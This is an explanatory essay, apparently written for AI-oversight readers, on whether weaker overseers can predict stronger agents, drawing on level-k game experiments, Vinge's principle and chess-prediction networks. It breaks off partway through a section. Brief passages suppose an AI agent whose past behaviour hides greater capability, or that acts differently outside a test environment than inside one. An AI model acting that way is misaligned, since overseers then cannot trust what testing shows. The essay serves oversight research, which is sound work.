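# Can weaker overseers predict stronger agents? The evidence from level-k experiments

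## What is level-k reasoning, and what would it mean to predict a deeper reasoner?

An overseer is a person, institution or AI model responsible for checking another agent, and it has to anticipate what that agent will do. Increasingly, the agent is an AI system that reasons better than its overseer on at least some tasks, and it is unclear how well a weaker reasoner can predict a stronger one. Researchers in behavioural game theory, which studies how real people play strategic games, have worked on a small version of this problem since the 1990s. Their main tool is level-k reasoning, a model that classifies players by how many steps of "I think that you think" they take.

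### The guessing game

The standard illustration is the guessing game, also called the p-beauty contest. Each player privately picks a number from 0 to 100. The player whose number is closest to a fraction p of the average wins a fixed prize, and tied players split it. The name "beauty contest" comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers find prettiest.

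If p = 2/3, a player who assumes that everyone else picks at random expects an average of 50 and picks two thirds of that, which is 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22. The next two steps give 15 and 10. After k steps the choice is 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches zero but never reaches it. Everyone choosing zero is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the one combination of choices from which no player can gain by deviating alone.

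Each of those steps is a level. A level-0 player does not reason strategically and is usually assumed to choose at random. A level-k player believes the others reason at level k−1 and plays a best response, which is the action with the highest payoff given that belief. Level-1 therefore picks 33, level-2 picks 22 and level-3 picks 15.

Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, point out that no real player has to be level-0. Level-0 can exist only in a level-1 player's beliefs about other people, and in a level-2 player's beliefs about those beliefs. When researchers estimate how many real players are level-0, they usually get zero or close to it.

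There is a second version of the idea. A level-3 player in the level-k model is certain that everyone else is level-2, which is a strange thing to be certain of. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player best respond to a mixture of all the lower levels instead. If f(h) is the true share of level-h players in the population, a level-k player believes that the share is

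f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)] for every h below k, and zero for everything else.

In other words, she gets the proportions of the shallower players right and leaves everyone else out. The authors assume that the true shares follow a Poisson distribution, a bell-like curve for whole numbers that a single parameter, the average number of steps, pins down completely. They recommend an average of 1.5. With that value a level-2 player thinks that 40 percent of the others are level-0 and 60 percent are level-1. She expects an average of 40 and picks 27. Carrying the same arithmetic upwards, for a large group, gives this:

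| Level | Choice under level-k | Choice under cognitive hierarchy (average 1.5 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | random, averaging 50 | random, averaging 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The two models predict the same guess at level 1 but different guesses at higher levels. Level-k guesses keep falling towards zero, while cognitive hierarchy guesses settle in the low twenties, because each extra step of reasoning adds only a small share of new opponents to the mix a player expects to face. Cognitive hierarchy players' beliefs about their opponents also become more accurate with depth, whereas level-k players' beliefs become less accurate. A level-6 player in the level-k model is certain that all her opponents are level 5, but no real group is made up only of level-5 players.

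### What people actually choose

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran sessions of 15 to 18 people, seated far apart in a classroom, and paid the winner of each round 20 German marks (about $13). Four sessions, with 67 people in total, used p = 2/3. Their average first choice was 36.7, and nobody picked zero.

Nagel sorted the choices into levels by drawing a band around each predicted number, counting 30 to 37 as level-1, 20 to 25 as level-2 and 13 to 16 as level-3. Almost half of the choices fell in the level-1 and level-2 bands, roughly a quarter in each. Only 6 to 10 percent of players reasoned three or more steps. The remaining two fifths or so chose numbers near 50, above it, or in the gaps between the bands, and these choices fit the model only as level-0 or error.

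The peaks moved when p changed, which is stronger evidence for level-k reasoning than peaks at 33 and 22 alone, since people might like those numbers for some other reason. With p = 1/2, the level-2 number is 12.5, and nearly 30 percent of players chose a number close to it. In every treatment, choices fell in the predicted bands more often than expected by chance, at the 5 percent significance level or better. But as Collins points out in *Level-k thinking*, a match between the numbers and the theory doesn't establish that the players were thinking in these steps.

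Two thirds of the actual average was about 25, at the edge of the level-2 band. So two-step reasoners had the best chance of winning, and anyone who reasoned all the way down to zero would have lost.

Each group played four rounds and saw the results after every one. The numbers fell steadily, but Nagel concludes that experience did not deepen people's reasoning. That seems right for the typical player. If one counts steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps remained the most common choice, at 31 percent of players in the second round, 46 percent in the third and 48 percent in the fourth. However, the share taking three steps doubled over the same rounds, from 12 to 25 percent.

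Later studies have also generally found low levels of reasoning, but their estimates of the average differ. Camerer's group fitted a one-parameter model to 24 sets of guessing-game data and got a median estimate of 1.61 steps. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, fitted the same model to ten data sets of two-player games and got between 0.51 and 0.59. Differences between the games may explain some of this large gap, but it is still a reason not to assume that people reason about one and a half steps deep in every setting.

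### Nobody in these models expects a deeper player

Both models assume that every player believes everyone else reasons less deeply than she does. This makes the models awkward to apply to the overseer's problem. A level-2 player in the level-k model is sure that she faces level-1 players. In the cognitive hierarchy model, she allows for level-0 players as well, but gives zero probability to meeting anyone at level 2 or above.

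Camerer and colleagues defend this assumption on psychological grounds. Working memory limits how long a chain of beliefs people can follow, and people do not always know their own limits, so it is plausible that they fail to imagine longer chains. They leave out their equals because of overconfidence, which psychologists have documented for many skills. The assumption also removes the need for the circular calculation that the models were designed to avoid, in which a player has to find a choice that still makes sense when her equals make it too. When Camerer and colleagues let players recognise their equals, the model fit five data sets less well.

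The direct evidence supports the assumption only in part. In experiments designed to separate rival models, *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) found "downward looking beliefs" in only some games. In that paper, the term means that players underestimate how sharply others respond to payoffs.

In the level-k model, a level-2 player who meets a level-4 player expects a pick of 33, but her opponent picks 10. The models have no rule for what she does if somebody tells her beforehand that her opponent reasons more deeply, or if she sees the 10. Ordinary learning would not help her either, because she gives deeper opponents a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, keeps a zero probability at zero whatever she sees. A cognitive hierarchy player who sees a 10 would have to attribute it to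 a level-0 player who happened to pick a low number, even if it came from deeper reasoning.

The sophistication gap is the predicted agent's level minus the predictor's level. Every player in level-k theory believes this gap is negative, and the theory describes what players do given that belief. It therefore doesn't cover an overseer who knows the gap is positive. Only experiments can show whether real people in that position are as unable to predict the agent as the formula implies.

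### The level a player shows and the level a player can reach

A player who chooses 22 has acted like a level-2 player, but she may be able to reason more than two steps. She may have followed the reasoning all the way down to zero and judged, correctly, that the other players would not. Her observed level, which is the level her choice matches, can therefore be well below her reasoning limit, which is the greatest number of steps she can take in that game.

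The clearest illustration comes from three newspapers. Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999), in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, analysed guessing games that the *Financial Times*, the Spanish daily *Expansión* and the German magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* ran for their readers, with about 7,900 entrants and one to two weeks to think. The popular numbers were 33, 22 and the equilibrium. Many readers also explained their choice. From the *Spektrum* entries the researchers sampled 50 in which the reader had described the full chain of reasoning down to the equilibrium, and 29 of those 50 had then picked a higher number anyway. The average choice in the sample was 6, which on the formula would pass for about level-5. These readers had no limit at level-5. They had followed the argument to its end and come back up, because they expected others to stop early. (They came back up too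 little. The winning number in *Spektrum* was 14.7.)

Researchers still dispute how often players reason at low levels because of their beliefs about opponents and how often because of their own cognitive limits. Crawford and colleagues think beliefs explain most low-level play but call the evidence inconclusive. *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (2012) reports an experiment in which players' choices depended crucially on what they believed about their opponents. This matters to an overseer because an agent that has only ever shown two steps of reasoning may be capable of six, and its past behaviour against weak opponents would not reveal the difference.

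### Three things one might try to predict

"Can a weaker reasoner predict a stronger one?" is too vague to answer until somebody says what the prediction is about.

The hardest thing to predict is the player's exact action. In the guessing game, the score is the prediction error, which is the distance between the number the predictor expects and the number the player picks. If the predictor expects 22 and the player picks 15, the error is 7. In many other games, the actions are unordered options such as "left" and "right", so the natural score is the share of choices the predictor gets right.

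A predictor can also forecast the distribution of actions, with a certain percentage of choices near 33, another near 22, and a few elsewhere. A single choice can't prove such a forecast right or wrong, so it must be scored by the probability it gave to the choices people made. Wright and Leyton-Brown fit each model on one part of the data, then score it by the total probability it assigned to choices in a separate part. The best of the established models combined a limited number of reasoning steps with errors that become rarer the more payoff they lose the player, and it predicted choices much better than Nash equilibrium.

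Because this kind of score multiplies probabilities together, a forecast that gives zero probability to something that then happens gets the worst possible score, whatever else it got right. When players average 1.5 steps of reasoning, 22 percent of them are level-0 players who choose at random. The forecast therefore gives every whole number from 0 to 100 at least a 0.2 percent chance, and a surprising choice lowers the score a lot but not to the worst possible value. If a predictor is sure that nobody reasons more deeply than she does and leaves no room for noise, her forecast can give zero probability to a choice that someone makes.

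The last target is the final outcome, meaning who wins or how much each side earns. The predictor is scored on whether she named the right result, or on how much probability she gave it. Outcomes can be far easier to predict than actions, and the two-player guessing game is an extreme case. The lower number always wins, because two thirds of the average is always closer to it than to the higher number. If an observer knows only that Ann reasons more deeply than Ben, that neither picks at random, and that deeper reasoning leads to a lower number, she can predict that Ann will win without knowing whether Ann will pick 20 or 2.

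An overseer can also predict an action without being able to predict the outcome. In a large group, the winning number depends on everyone's choice, so knowing one clever player's exact number is little help in predicting whether she will win. Being good at predicting one of these targets is therefore poor evidence of being good at predicting another, and an overseer needs to know which one the job requires. Someone who must block a particular harmful step needs to predict the action, while someone deciding whether to deploy a system at all may need only the distribution or the outcome.

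### A level is not an IQ

A level counts steps of strategic reasoning. It does not measure general intelligence, and in some ways it is not a stable measure of the player. Georganas, Healy and Weber describe a level as a measure of strategic sophistication or, more precisely, of what a player believes about her opponents' sophistication.

Levels also vary with training and time to think. Across the 17 versions of the game that Nagel and colleagues compared, undergraduates in the Bonn laboratory never chose the equilibrium, while 20 to 40 percent of game theorists and game theory students did. About 7 percent of students in Barcelona with hardly any game theory chose it when they had a week to think. Cognitive capacity also plays some part. Camerer's group cite a study in which working memory correlated modestly with the tendency to eliminate strategies that could never be worth playing. But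 a high level doesn't guarantee doing well, since anyone who picked zero in those classrooms would have done badly.

The same caution applies even more strongly to AI systems. The gap between an AI overseer and agent is usually a difference in measured capability, such as a rating or test scores, and level-k theory doesn't guarantee that this kind of gap behaves like a gap in steps of reasoning.

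## How should prediction error grow with the gap, according to the theory?

In level-k theory, how prediction error changes with the sophistication gap depends on the game, even when the gap is an exact count of reasoning steps. In some games the error rises and then levels off. In others it appears and disappears in a cycle, or disappears once the predictor reaches a certain depth. The guessing game is the easiest place to start, because the choices are numbers and the error is a distance. The derivation is original arithmetic from the definitions, not a result from the literature.

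### The guessing game

A level-k predictor believes that the other players are level k−1, so she expects them to pick 50p^(k−1). Suppose the player she wants to predict is actually d levels deeper than she is. That player picks 50p^(k+d), and the prediction error is

50p^(k−1) − 50p^(k+d) = 50p^(k−1) × (1 − p^(d+1)).

With p = 2/3, a level-1 predictor expects 50. A fellow level-1 player picks 33.3, so she is off by 16.7 before the gap has even opened. Larger gaps give these errors:

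| Gap | Level-1 predictor (expects 50) | Level-2 predictor (expects 33.3) | Level-3 predictor (expects 22.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 27.8 | 18.5 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 35.2 | 23.5 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 17.8 |
| Ceiling | 50 | 33.3 | 22.2 |

The assumption that nobody expects to meet an equal causes the error at gap 0 and makes the exponent d+1 instead of d.

Each extra level adds two thirds as much error as the level before it. For the level-1 predictor, the additions are 16.7, 11.1, 7.4 and 4.9. Her total error can never exceed the number she expected, because nobody can pick below zero. Most of the error therefore arises at small gaps, and at gap 1 it is already 56 percent of the maximum.

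Deeper predictors have a lower maximum error, but at a given gap, every predictor's error is the same fraction of its maximum. The level-3 predictor makes smaller errors only because its errors can't exceed 22, not because it understands deeper players any better.

The levelling off also depends on measuring error by subtraction. If error is instead the level-1 predictor's expectation divided by the actual pick, it is 1.5 at gap 0 and about 5 at gap 3, and it keeps growing without limit. One argument for using the ratio is that each step of reasoning multiplies the number by p, which is why Nagel drew the bands around each level on a logarithmic scale. Neither measure shows how an error affects a player's winnings, because only the closest player wins the prize, and a miss of 10 can lose it just as a miss of 40 can.

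The formula is an approximation, because a player's own number counts towards the average. In a group of 15 to 18, the best reply to random play is about 32.6 instead of 33.3. Nagel saw no sign that players tried to work this out.

### Small changes to the game change the curve

If p = 0.9, the level-1 predictor's errors at gaps 0 to 3 are 5, 9.5, 13.6 and 17.2, so they grow almost linearly. If p = 1/2, the errors are 25, 37.5, 43.8 and 46.9, so they have nearly stopped growing by gap 3.

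Nagel also ran sessions with p = 4/3, where each step of reasoning raises the number. Level-1 players pick 66.7 and level-2 players pick 88.9. Level-3 players would pick 118.5, but the maximum is 100, so they and all deeper players pick 100. A level-1 predictor expects 50, so her errors for players at levels 1 to 4 are 16.7, 38.9, 50 and 50. The second step adds more error than the first, the third adds less, and later steps add none. A level-4 predictor expects 100 and is right about every player at her own level or deeper.

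The number of players also matters, because with only two the lower number always wins. *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability* (Liu, 2024) shows that everyone from level 1 upwards then picks zero. The proof uses cognitive hierarchy beliefs, but the result also holds in the level-k model. A level-1 predictor is therefore off by 50 at every gap, while a level-2 predictor is never wrong about anyone at her level or above. Camerer and colleagues report that real players pick zero more often in two-player games than in three-player games, but not nearly as often as their model predicts.

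### Rock-paper-scissors: right by accident

Suppose level-0 players always throw rock. Level-1 players throw paper, level-2 players throw scissors, and level-3 players throw rock again, so the throws repeat every three levels. A level-k predictor expects the level k−1 throw, so she is right about deeper players only at gaps 2, 5, 8 and so on.

A level-1 predictor expects rock and throws paper. Her level-3 opponent throws rock, so she predicts correctly and wins, but she wrongly thinks her opponent doesn't reason at all. Against a level-2 opponent, who is closer to her own depth, she loses. Correct predictions in this game are therefore weak evidence that the predictor has the right model of the agent.

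Researchers face the same ambiguity when they try to infer people's levels from their choices. *Cyclic game dynamics driven by iterated reasoning*, by Frey and Goldstone (2012), points out that a throw of rock might reflect zero, three or six steps of reasoning. Their solution was the Mod Game, in which players choose from 24 numbers arranged in a circle and score a point for every other player whose number is exactly one lower, with 1 beating 24. If everybody reasons from the same starting number, each extra level moves a player's choice one place round the circle. The error at gap d, measured the shortest way round, is then d+1 places up to gap 11, where it peaks at 12. It shrinks after that and reaches zero only at gap 23. Few people reason more than three steps, so in practice an experimenter would see only the linear growth.

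The length of the cycle also depends on what level-0 players do. *Behavior in Strategic Settings* (2019) analysed rock-paper-scissors matches on a Facebook app that showed players their opponent's past throws. There, a level-1 player best responds to the opponent's history. A level-2 player expects the opponent to do the same to her, so her throw depends on her own history. Odd levels therefore respond to the opponent's history and even levels to the player's own, so the cycle takes six levels instead of three. The predictor is then guaranteed a lucky hit only at gaps of 5, 11 and so on.

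In some games, the predicted action alternates from one level to the next. Camerer and colleagues discuss a game in which firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. Level-1 players expect half of the others to enter, so they enter if the market has room for more than half. Level-2 players expect those markets to be overcrowded and stay out, so level-3 players enter. A level-k predictor is therefore right about agents one level deeper than she is and wrong about agents at her own level. Camerer and colleagues count this alternation against the level-k model because real entry rates rise smoothly with the size of the market.

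### Games that end after a few rounds of elimination

A player's action is dominated if some other action gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. A rational player never chooses a dominated action, and a player who knows that her opponent is rational can rule out the opponent's dominated actions too. Ruling them out may leave some of her own remaining actions dominated, and so on. In some games this process ends with a single action for each player.

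Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, use a small example. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Middle** | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |

Right always gives the column player nothing, so the first round of elimination removes it. Without Right, Down is the row player's worst action against both remaining columns, so the second round removes Down. Left then always gives the column player more than Centre, so the third round removes Centre. Against Left, Up gives the row player more than Middle, so the fourth round removes Middle, leaving only Up and Left.

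Now suppose that level-0 players choose Down and Right, which is one of the starting points that Liu and Ziegler consider. Working upwards with best responses gives this:

| Level | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Down | Right |
| 1 | Down | Centre |
| 2 | Middle | Centre |
| 3 | Middle | Left |
| 4 and above | Up | Left |

In a game that takes R rounds to solve, a predictor who reaches level R+1 is right about everyone at her level or deeper, so the size of the gap makes no difference. A level-5 column player, for example, expects Up and is right whether the gap is 1 or 100. Below that threshold, accuracy is uneven. A level-3 column player correctly expects her equals to choose Middle but is wrong about everyone deeper, while a level-4 column player also expects Middle and is wrong about every row player at her level or deeper. Experimenters have used a dominance-solvable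 game in the laboratory, partly because the levels start to choose differently in a known order.

This is the most encouraging case for a weaker overseer, because she only has to reach the end of the problem and doesn't have to match the agent's depth. It helps only if the problem has an end that she can reach.

The result also depends on two assumptions. The first is that level-0 players start at Down and Right. If they choose at random instead, the row player's choices settle at level 2 rather than level 4, and if they start at Up and Left, predictors are right from the beginning. The second is that each player is certain her opponent is exactly one level below her. Liu and Ziegler study a looser theory in which a player may hold any belief about her opponent's level, as long as it is lower than her own. Under that theory, with Down and Right still as the starting point, row players at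 level 4 and above might choose any of the three actions, because each player might believe that she faces a level-0 opponent.

Liu and Ziegler prove a general version of this. If no assumption specifies what level-0 players do, the looser theory rules out only actions that are not a best response to any belief, however high the player's level. Assuming only that everyone thinks the others are shallower therefore predicts very little, and the neat patterns above come from the extra assumptions.

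### When players expect a mixture of levels

In *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) design software for self-driving cars. They warn that a level-k rule, which expects the other driver to be at exactly level k−1, may lead to poor decisions if that driver is at a different level. Their simulated car instead assigns probabilities to several levels and revises them as it watches the other driver.

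The spread is simpler in the cognitive hierarchy model, where each player expects opponents from all the lower levels in their true proportions. If players average 1.5 steps of reasoning, a level-2 player expects 40 percent of her opponents to be level-0 and 60 percent to be level-1. She expects their picks to average 40, so she picks 26.7.

A level-3 player has the same beliefs as a level-2 player, except that she adds level-2 players, who make up 31 percent of the opponents she imagines. Each higher level likewise adds the players one level below it, who make up 13 percent of a level-4 player's imagined opponents, 5 percent of a level-5 player's and 1 percent of a level-6 player's. Beliefs therefore converge, and the picks in the guessing game settle at about 22.3. Camerer and colleagues point out that there is then nothing to gain from thinking harder.

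This changes the error curve a good deal. A level-2 predictor in the cognitive hierarchy model misses by 13.3 at gap 0, 16.1 at gap 1, 17.2 at gap 2 and 17.5 at gap 3, with a ceiling of 17.7. A level-2 predictor in the level-k model has a smaller error at gap 0, 11.1, but a ceiling almost twice as high.

Going deeper does not bring the error on individuals down to zero, though. Even a very deep cognitive hierarchy player expects 33.5 and sees other deep players pick about 22, because she is forecasting the whole group and they are an unusual part of it. If the target is the group's average, she does extremely well. The level-k predictor gets worse at this after level 2:

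| Predictor's level | Cognitive hierarchy: expected average | Error (true average 33.5) | Level-k: expected average | Error (true average 30.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | +16.5 | 50 | +19.7 |
| 2 | 40 | +6.5 | 33.3 | +3.0 |
| 3 | 35.9 | +2.4 | 22.2 | −8.1 |
| 4 | 34.3 | +0.8 | 14.8 | −15.5 |

(Both columns use the same population, with an average of 1.5 steps. The true averages differ because players in the two models pick different numbers.)

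The cycle in rock-paper-scissors also disappears. Suppose again that level-0 players throw rock, and that a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Level-1 players throw paper. A level-2 player expects 40 percent rock and 60 percent paper, so she also throws paper, which earns her 0.4 on average, while scissors would earn 0.2. Everyone from level 3 upwards throws scissors, because most of the players they imagine throw paper. A level-3 predictor's best guess is therefore paper, which is wrong for everyone at her own level or deeper, so she is never correct by luck at gap 2 or any other gap.

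The result for elimination games is much the same as before, at least once some players reach the equilibrium. Camerer and colleagues show that if level-k players choose a pure equilibrium action, one with no randomising, all deeper players choose it too. Players one level up imagine the same mixture of opponents as level-k players do, plus some level-k players. The action is a best response to the original mixture, which is why level-k players chose it, and by the definition of equilibrium it is also a best response to the added level-k players.

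These numbers assume an average level of 1.5, but the average varies between populations. If it is 0.55, in the middle of Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimated range, a level-2 player expects 44 and picks 29. If it is 3.7, as Camerer and colleagues estimated for a sample of game theorists, she expects 37 and picks 25. As the average grows very large, players believe that almost everyone else is at the level just below theirs, and the model approaches level-k. So beliefs converge more slowly in sophisticated populations, which are the ones an overseer would worry about.

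The shape of the error curve depends on the game, the measure of error, and what players believe about each other. The theory gives no reason to expect a particular shape when researchers plot AI oversight success against a gap in Elo score, a rating based on who beats whom.

### Do real players hold these beliefs?

*S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) gives a two-action example in which level-1 players choose one action and level-2 players choose the other. The level-k model fits any split of choices perfectly here, because everyone who chose the first action can be labeled level-1 and everyone else level-2. To test the model, researchers therefore have to fix the share of players at each level in advance or measure what people believe as well as what they choose.

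Goeree and García-Pola measured players' beliefs and report that the results refute the level-k account of beliefs in every game in their paper. The level-k model predicts identical behaviour in two of the games, which makes them a particularly direct test. Players' average beliefs did not differ significantly between these two games, but their choices did.

The Facebook data give another reason for doubt. *Behavior in Strategic Settings* estimates that experienced players ignored the available history on about 74 percent of throws, best responded to the opponent's history on 18.5 percent, and went one step further on 7.7 percent. The app made that further step harder by not showing players their own past throws. Still, a predictor who assumed that all her opponents were at level 1 would have been wrong about most of their throws.

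However, players can predict others' actions badly and still know which action is best for themselves. For 78 percent of the beliefs in Goeree and García-Pola's experiment, the best action was the same as it would have been under the true frequencies of play.

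## Is it impossible to predict an agent smarter than oneself?

According to one well-known argument, nobody can reliably predict the exact moves of a smarter agent in any game complicated enough to matter. If this is right, the exact shape of the error curve seems unimportant.

The idea that no one can predict a smarter agent began as a problem in writing fiction. The science-fiction author Vernor Vinge once tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, and his editor, John Campbell, told him that no one could write that story. *Vinge's Law*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives the rule that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew from this: characters can't be much smarter than their authors, because an author who really knew how such a character would think would have to be that smart too. Authors can cheat a little, for example by spending months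 on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds.

According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, real agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent agents in domains where perfect play is out of reach. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could play at least as well by making the same moves.

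### The argument, step by step

Suppose that Ann is a stronger chess player than Ben.

1. Assume that Ben can predict Ann's exact move in any position.
2. Ben can then make that move himself.
3. A player who always makes Ann's moves plays as well as Ann.
4. So Ben plays as well as Ann, which contradicts the starting point that she is stronger.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) presents the same reasoning as a proof about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. The logic is valid, but the first step assumes a lot.

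The argument assumes that Ben predicts every move correctly. If a game lasts 40 moves and Ben predicts 95 percent of Ann's moves, he will go wrong about twice a game when he plays his own predictions, and two mistakes can easily lose a chess game. The argument is therefore compatible with a weaker player being right 95 percent of the time. Yampolskiy accepts this. He claims only that nobody can predict a smarter system "precisely and consistently", and he says that statistical prediction can still do better than chance.

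The argument implies that at least some of Ben's errors fall on the moves that make Ann the stronger player. If he were wrong only when his guess was as good as her actual move, he could play as well as she does by making the moves he predicts. Those errors should worry an overseer more than the average error rate does, since a predictor with a very good record could still miss the few moves that matter.

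The first step also assumes that Ben predicts in advance, in the time available, using only his own abilities. Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted its moves by running a second copy, so Arbital limits the principle to prediction without machine aid. A reader commenting on the page points out that a person could in theory do all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. This would take absurdly long, but it shows that part of the gap is in speed. An overseer who can run a copy of an AI system in a test environment can likewise find out what it does there without being as clever as the system, but this helps only if the system behaves the same way outside the test.

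Some domains are too simple for the principle to apply. In noughts and crosses, anyone can learn to play perfectly, so no opponent can be better than a well-prepared human. Such games resemble the dominance-solvable games in which a predictor only has to reach the last round of elimination. Even so, the predictor may not know which opening move a perfect player will choose, because every opening leads to a draw with correct play and the player has no reason to prefer one over another.

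### Easy moves and hard moves

Many moves in complicated games are easy to predict too. If a player loses a piece and can take one back, even a beginner expects her to do so. Regan (2015), in *Depth of Satisficing*, estimates that most chess positions are clear enough for beginners to find the best move more than 40 percent of the time.

In *Measuring Level-K Reasoning, Satisficing, and Human Error in Game-Play Data*, the computer scientist Regan and his student Tamal Biswas relate level-k thinking to search depth in chess, which is roughly how many moves ahead a player looks. They had strong chess programs evaluate over a million moves from tournament games at increasing depths. Players rated around 2700, which is close to world-championship level, found the best move 70 percent of the time when its value hardly changed with depth, but only 30 percent of the time when a shallow search badly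 undervalued it.

Regan's main example comes from the 2008 world championship match between Vladimir Kramnik and Viswanathan Anand. Kramnik made a capture that a chess program also rated well when it searched 9 to 14 steps deep. At greater depth, the program found a reply that refuted it. On Regan's reading, Kramnik foresaw Anand's next five replies but missed the sixth, and he resigned when Anand played it. The players were close in strength, so the example doesn't test prediction across a large gap, but it does show that a player can predict most of an opponent's moves and still lose by missing one.

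Depth also separates stronger players from weaker ones in these data. For moves that were mistakes, Regan and Biswas worked out how deep the program had to search before it preferred the better move. This depth was close to zero for novices and rose steadily with rating, but was only slightly above 10 for the best players in the world.

### Surer of the result, less sure of the move

A companion claim to Vinge's principle is that as a chess program gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to explain how both can be true.

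Suppose someone playing against Deep Blue writes down a probability for each of its possible next moves. If there are 20 legal moves and she has no idea which it will choose, she can give each 5 percent. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

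She should also react in opposite ways to surprising moves from the two players. If RandomBlue makes a move she thought unlikely, the move is probably a blunder, and she can expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue makes the same move, the move probably has an advantage she missed. So besides assigning probabilities to Deep Blue's next move, she also believes that it chooses moves because they help it win.

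An observer who can't play chess could forecast the result of a match from the two players' ratings, and her confidence could grow quickly as the gap between them widens. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 100 points above her opponent can expect to score 64 percent, counting a draw as half a win. This rises to 76 percent at 200 points, 91 percent at 400 and 99 percent at 800.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement in *Chessformer*. They trained small neural networks on games that the chess program Leela Chess Zero had played against itself. Leela had used a much larger network and searched about 600 positions before each move, while the small networks did not search. Given a position, the best small network predicted Leela's move 58.5 percent of the time and the game's result (win, draw or loss) 89 percent of the time. A network of similar size,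 trained on human games, predicted 55.4 percent of the moves correctly but only 62.8 percent of the results.

The engine's moves were about as predictable as human moves, but the results of its games were far more predictable than those of human games, plausibly because humans often throw away winning positions and strong engines rarely do. The networks learned from different data, so the comparison isn't clean. The 58.5 percent accuracy understates how well the network modeled the engine. Leela's choices were partly random, and many positions have several equally good moves, so no predictor could have come close to 100 percent.

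Predicting the outcome in this way depends on knowing the agent's goal. We know that Deep Blue's goal is to win at chess, but an overseer who isn't sure of an AI system's goal can be confident that the system will achieve it and still not know what the outcome will be. Arbital suggests that some intermediate steps may still be predictable, since gathering energy, for instance, is useful for many goals.

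### Predicting chess players across a rating gap

The principle rules out perfect prediction but leaves open how good imperfect prediction can be. Chess is a good domain for testing this because millions of recorded games include precise ratings for both players.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, built nine neural networks, called Maia, to predict human chess moves. They trained each network on 12 million Lichess games from one rating group, with the groups ranging from 1100 to 1900. They tested each network on all nine groups, using about 500,000 positions per group. They left out opening moves, which players often memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

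Each network did best on players near or slightly above the level it had learned from. Peak accuracies ran from 50.8 percent for the 1100 network to 52.9 percent for the 1900 network. The lowest accuracy in the study was 46 percent, when the 1900 network predicted weaker players rated 1100.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, later tested three of these networks over a wider range of players. They used three bands of players, and a 2025 follow-up from the same group, *Learning to Imitate with Less*, puts the boundaries at ratings of 1600 and 2000. The table gives the percentage of moves that each network predicted correctly:

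| Network learned from players rated | Players up to 1600 | Players from 1600 to 2000 | Players over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| 1500 | 50.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| 1900 | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 |

The 1100 network's accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points from the weakest band of players to the strongest. Players rated over 2000 are at least 800 points above the players it learned from and would beat them almost every time. The network still predicted 46 percent of the stronger players' moves, while guessing at random among the 20 or so legal moves would get about 5 percent right.

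Most of the 1100 network's errors had little to do with the skill gap. It missed 54 percent of the strongest band's moves. Tang and colleagues' model, Maia-2, still missed 46 percent, even though it learned from players at every level and takes both players' ratings into account. So the wrong training level explains at most about 8 of the 54 percentage points, and Maia-2's better design may account for some of those 8.

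The 1900 network's accuracy fell by 4.7 points between the strongest band of players and the weakest, nearly as much as the 1100 network's fell in the opposite direction. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between predictor and agent. In these data, accuracy fell slightly when the players being predicted were much stronger or much weaker than those the network had learned from.

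### A copy of weak players is not a weak player

The 1100 network's score doesn't measure how well an 1100-rated player would predict a master. All nine Maia networks have the same design and learned from the same number of games. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that 12 million games are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman play. The 1100 network has no less capacity to reason about chess than the 1900 network and differs only in the examples it has seen.

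A network that copies weak players can even play better than they do. *Transcendence* (2024) reports this for chess models trained only on games from players below a certain rating. One way this can happen is that different players make different blunders, so a model that always chooses the most popular move avoids many of them.

The Maia results therefore measure how well someone could predict strong players by assuming they play like weaker ones, given a vast record of the weaker players' games. A real 1100-rated player has no such record, but she might know that she is facing a master and adjust her guess, which the 1100 network can't do.

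McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also ran a comparison that comes closer to a real difference in strength. They gave the same positions to several versions of Leela from different stages of its training and counted how often each weaker version chose the same move as the strongest one. They did the same for Stockfish, another leading chess program, creating the weaker versions by limiting its search depth.

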